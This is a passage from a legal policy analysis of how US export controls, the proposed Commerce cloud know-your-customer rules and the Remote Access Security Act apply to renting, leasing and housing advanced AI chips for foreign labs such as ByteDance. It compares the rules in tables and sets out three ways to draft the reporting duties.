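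| Arrangement | Proposed rule of January 2024 | Proposal of September 2024 | Export controls after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance | No duties for the Malaysian company | No notice, since neither company is a covered U.S. person | License required |
| An American cloud company owns the chips and contracts in its own name | Identify ByteDance and report covered training runs | No cluster notice, since the cluster is too small | License required |
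| ByteDance owns the chips and a Malaysian landlord houses them | No duties for the landlord | No notice | License required for the export under the 2023 control |
| An American cloud company rents ByteDance the same number of chips in Texas | Identify ByteDance and report covered training runs | No cluster notice, since the cluster is too small | Section 744.24 does not apply |

The January 2024 and November 2026 texts are better seen as complements than as alternatives, as the two rows with an American cloud company show. In Malaysia, the company would need a license as well as a customer file; WilmerHale found no exception for data centers that American companies run. In Texas, only the 2024 proposed rule would apply. Patel also called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google but did not say where those companies' machines were.

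The November 2026 rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The American cloud company could therefore import chips for its ordinary customers without this license, but it would still need a license under section 744.24 to serve ByteDance at this scale.

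The result under section 744.24 could depend on how ByteDance uses the chips. BIS excluded data centers that provide computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content. The exporter must report the arrangement for the exclusion to apply. A cluster used only to choose which videos to show TikTok users might qualify, but not if ByteDance also used it to generate videos.

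### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, stating this in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirming it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency reasoned that a user who logs in to a distant server receives no controlled hardware, software or technology.

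BIS then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the matter. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would extend BIS's powers to cover foreign persons' remote access, through the internet, to items that the export regulations already govern. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its note. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

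WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the November 2026 rule. BIS relies on its authority over hardware, which lets it make permission to export certain chips depend on what the buyer will do with them. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power, but that support is weak evidence that it lacked authority, since agencies often want Congress to confirm powers that someone might challenge in court.

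That answer is stronger for new shipments than for chips already abroad. A seller that knows its chips are going to a data center for a Chinese lab is exporting them, and BIS is regulating their intended use. An operator that signs a Chinese customer three years after installing the chips is not exporting anything in the ordinary sense, so BIS has to treat the change of use as a transfer, which looks much more like regulating the service itself.

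BIS also claimed that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements. That rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads that phrase to cover chips whose main remote user is Chinese. It has invited companies that broke the 2023 rule to disclose their violations. The National Law Review predicts that this will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

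BIS's guidance from May 2025 makes the claim harder to accept. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS then considered it a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses when chips were supplied to cloud companies that would train models for Chinese companies. If a Chinese company's majority use of a data center had already required a license, BIS would probably have mentioned it in that guidance. The older control may still support BIS's reading, but a company accused over a 2024 contract would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

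The Remote Access Security Act could also matter for clusters inside the United States. The export regulations generally cover goods in the country even before anyone exports them, so a power over remote access to those goods might let BIS restrict a Chinese lab's use of a Texas cluster, which section 744.24 does not do.

### Three ways to draft for the doubtful cases

Commerce could borrow from these texts to settle the cases that the IaaS definition leaves uncertain. It could impose a duty on anyone who possesses a large cluster, anyone who gives a foreign person access to more than a stated amount of computing, or any company that provides a service the rule lists.

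| Case | Possession of a large cluster | Access above a stated amount | Express list of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab owns its chips and another firm runs them | Covers the lab | Covers the operator if running the machines counts as giving access | Covers the operator if the list includes operating contracts |
| A foreign lab keeps its own chips in a Texas landlord's building | Covers the lab if foreign holders have the duty | Misses the landlord unless housing chips counts as giving access | Covers the landlord if the list includes colocation |
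| A finance company leases chips to a foreign lab | Covers the lessor, the lab or both | Covers the lessor if a lease counts as giving access | Depends on which leases the list includes |
| An American lab trains a model for a foreign company | Covers the cluster but does not identify the foreign company | Covers the training if the duty includes access "for" a foreign person | Misses it unless the list includes training services |
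| A hacker rents one virtual server | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it if the list includes virtual servers |

A reporting duty based on possession would give Commerce a fairly complete register of the largest clusters, including those that labs build for themselves. To be useful here, the duty would have to cover foreign companies with machines in the United States, which the September 2024 proposal did not. The register would list the chips' locations but not their users. Commerce could fix this by requiring the holder to name any primary remote user under the 50 percent test that BIS now applies abroad, which a cluster's only customer would always meet.

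A threshold based on access would suit the training report better. It would apply to a foreign lab's share of a cluster, so the French lab with 16,000 chips would count even if its provider owned no other chips. A threshold of 12 million TPP would make providers report customers far too small to train the models that worried Commerce in 2024, while a threshold of 100,000 chips would miss the French lab. The duty should also apply to anyone "in possession of, or responsible for" the hardware, the wording WilmerHale uses to describe the November 2026 rule, so that providers could not avoid it by splitting a rental into a lease and an operating contract.

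An explicit list of included and excluded services would be the smallest change to the existing draft, and the only one of the three that keeps the original focus on hackers. Commerce already names bare-metal servers as included and domain registration as excluded. It could add that the definition excludes colocation with ordinary connectivity, covers an operating contract only if the operator supplies computing equipment, and covers a lease if the lessor must keep the chips working. However, companies can design services around a list. One defense is to base an entry on how the customer uses the computing rather than on the name of the service, as the recommender exclusion does.

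Each choice also needs its own legal basis. A list that clarifies the existing definition could rest on Trump's 2021 order. A register of clusters would fit the Defense Production Act, but Commerce would have to justify it as a study of American industry, not as a way to police foreign customers. A duty based on access inside the United States is the hardest to support, because section 744.24 depends on exports and the instruction to report foreign training runs ended when Trump revoked Order 14110. For that duty, Commerce would probably need a new order under IEEPA or a statute like the Remote Access Security Act.
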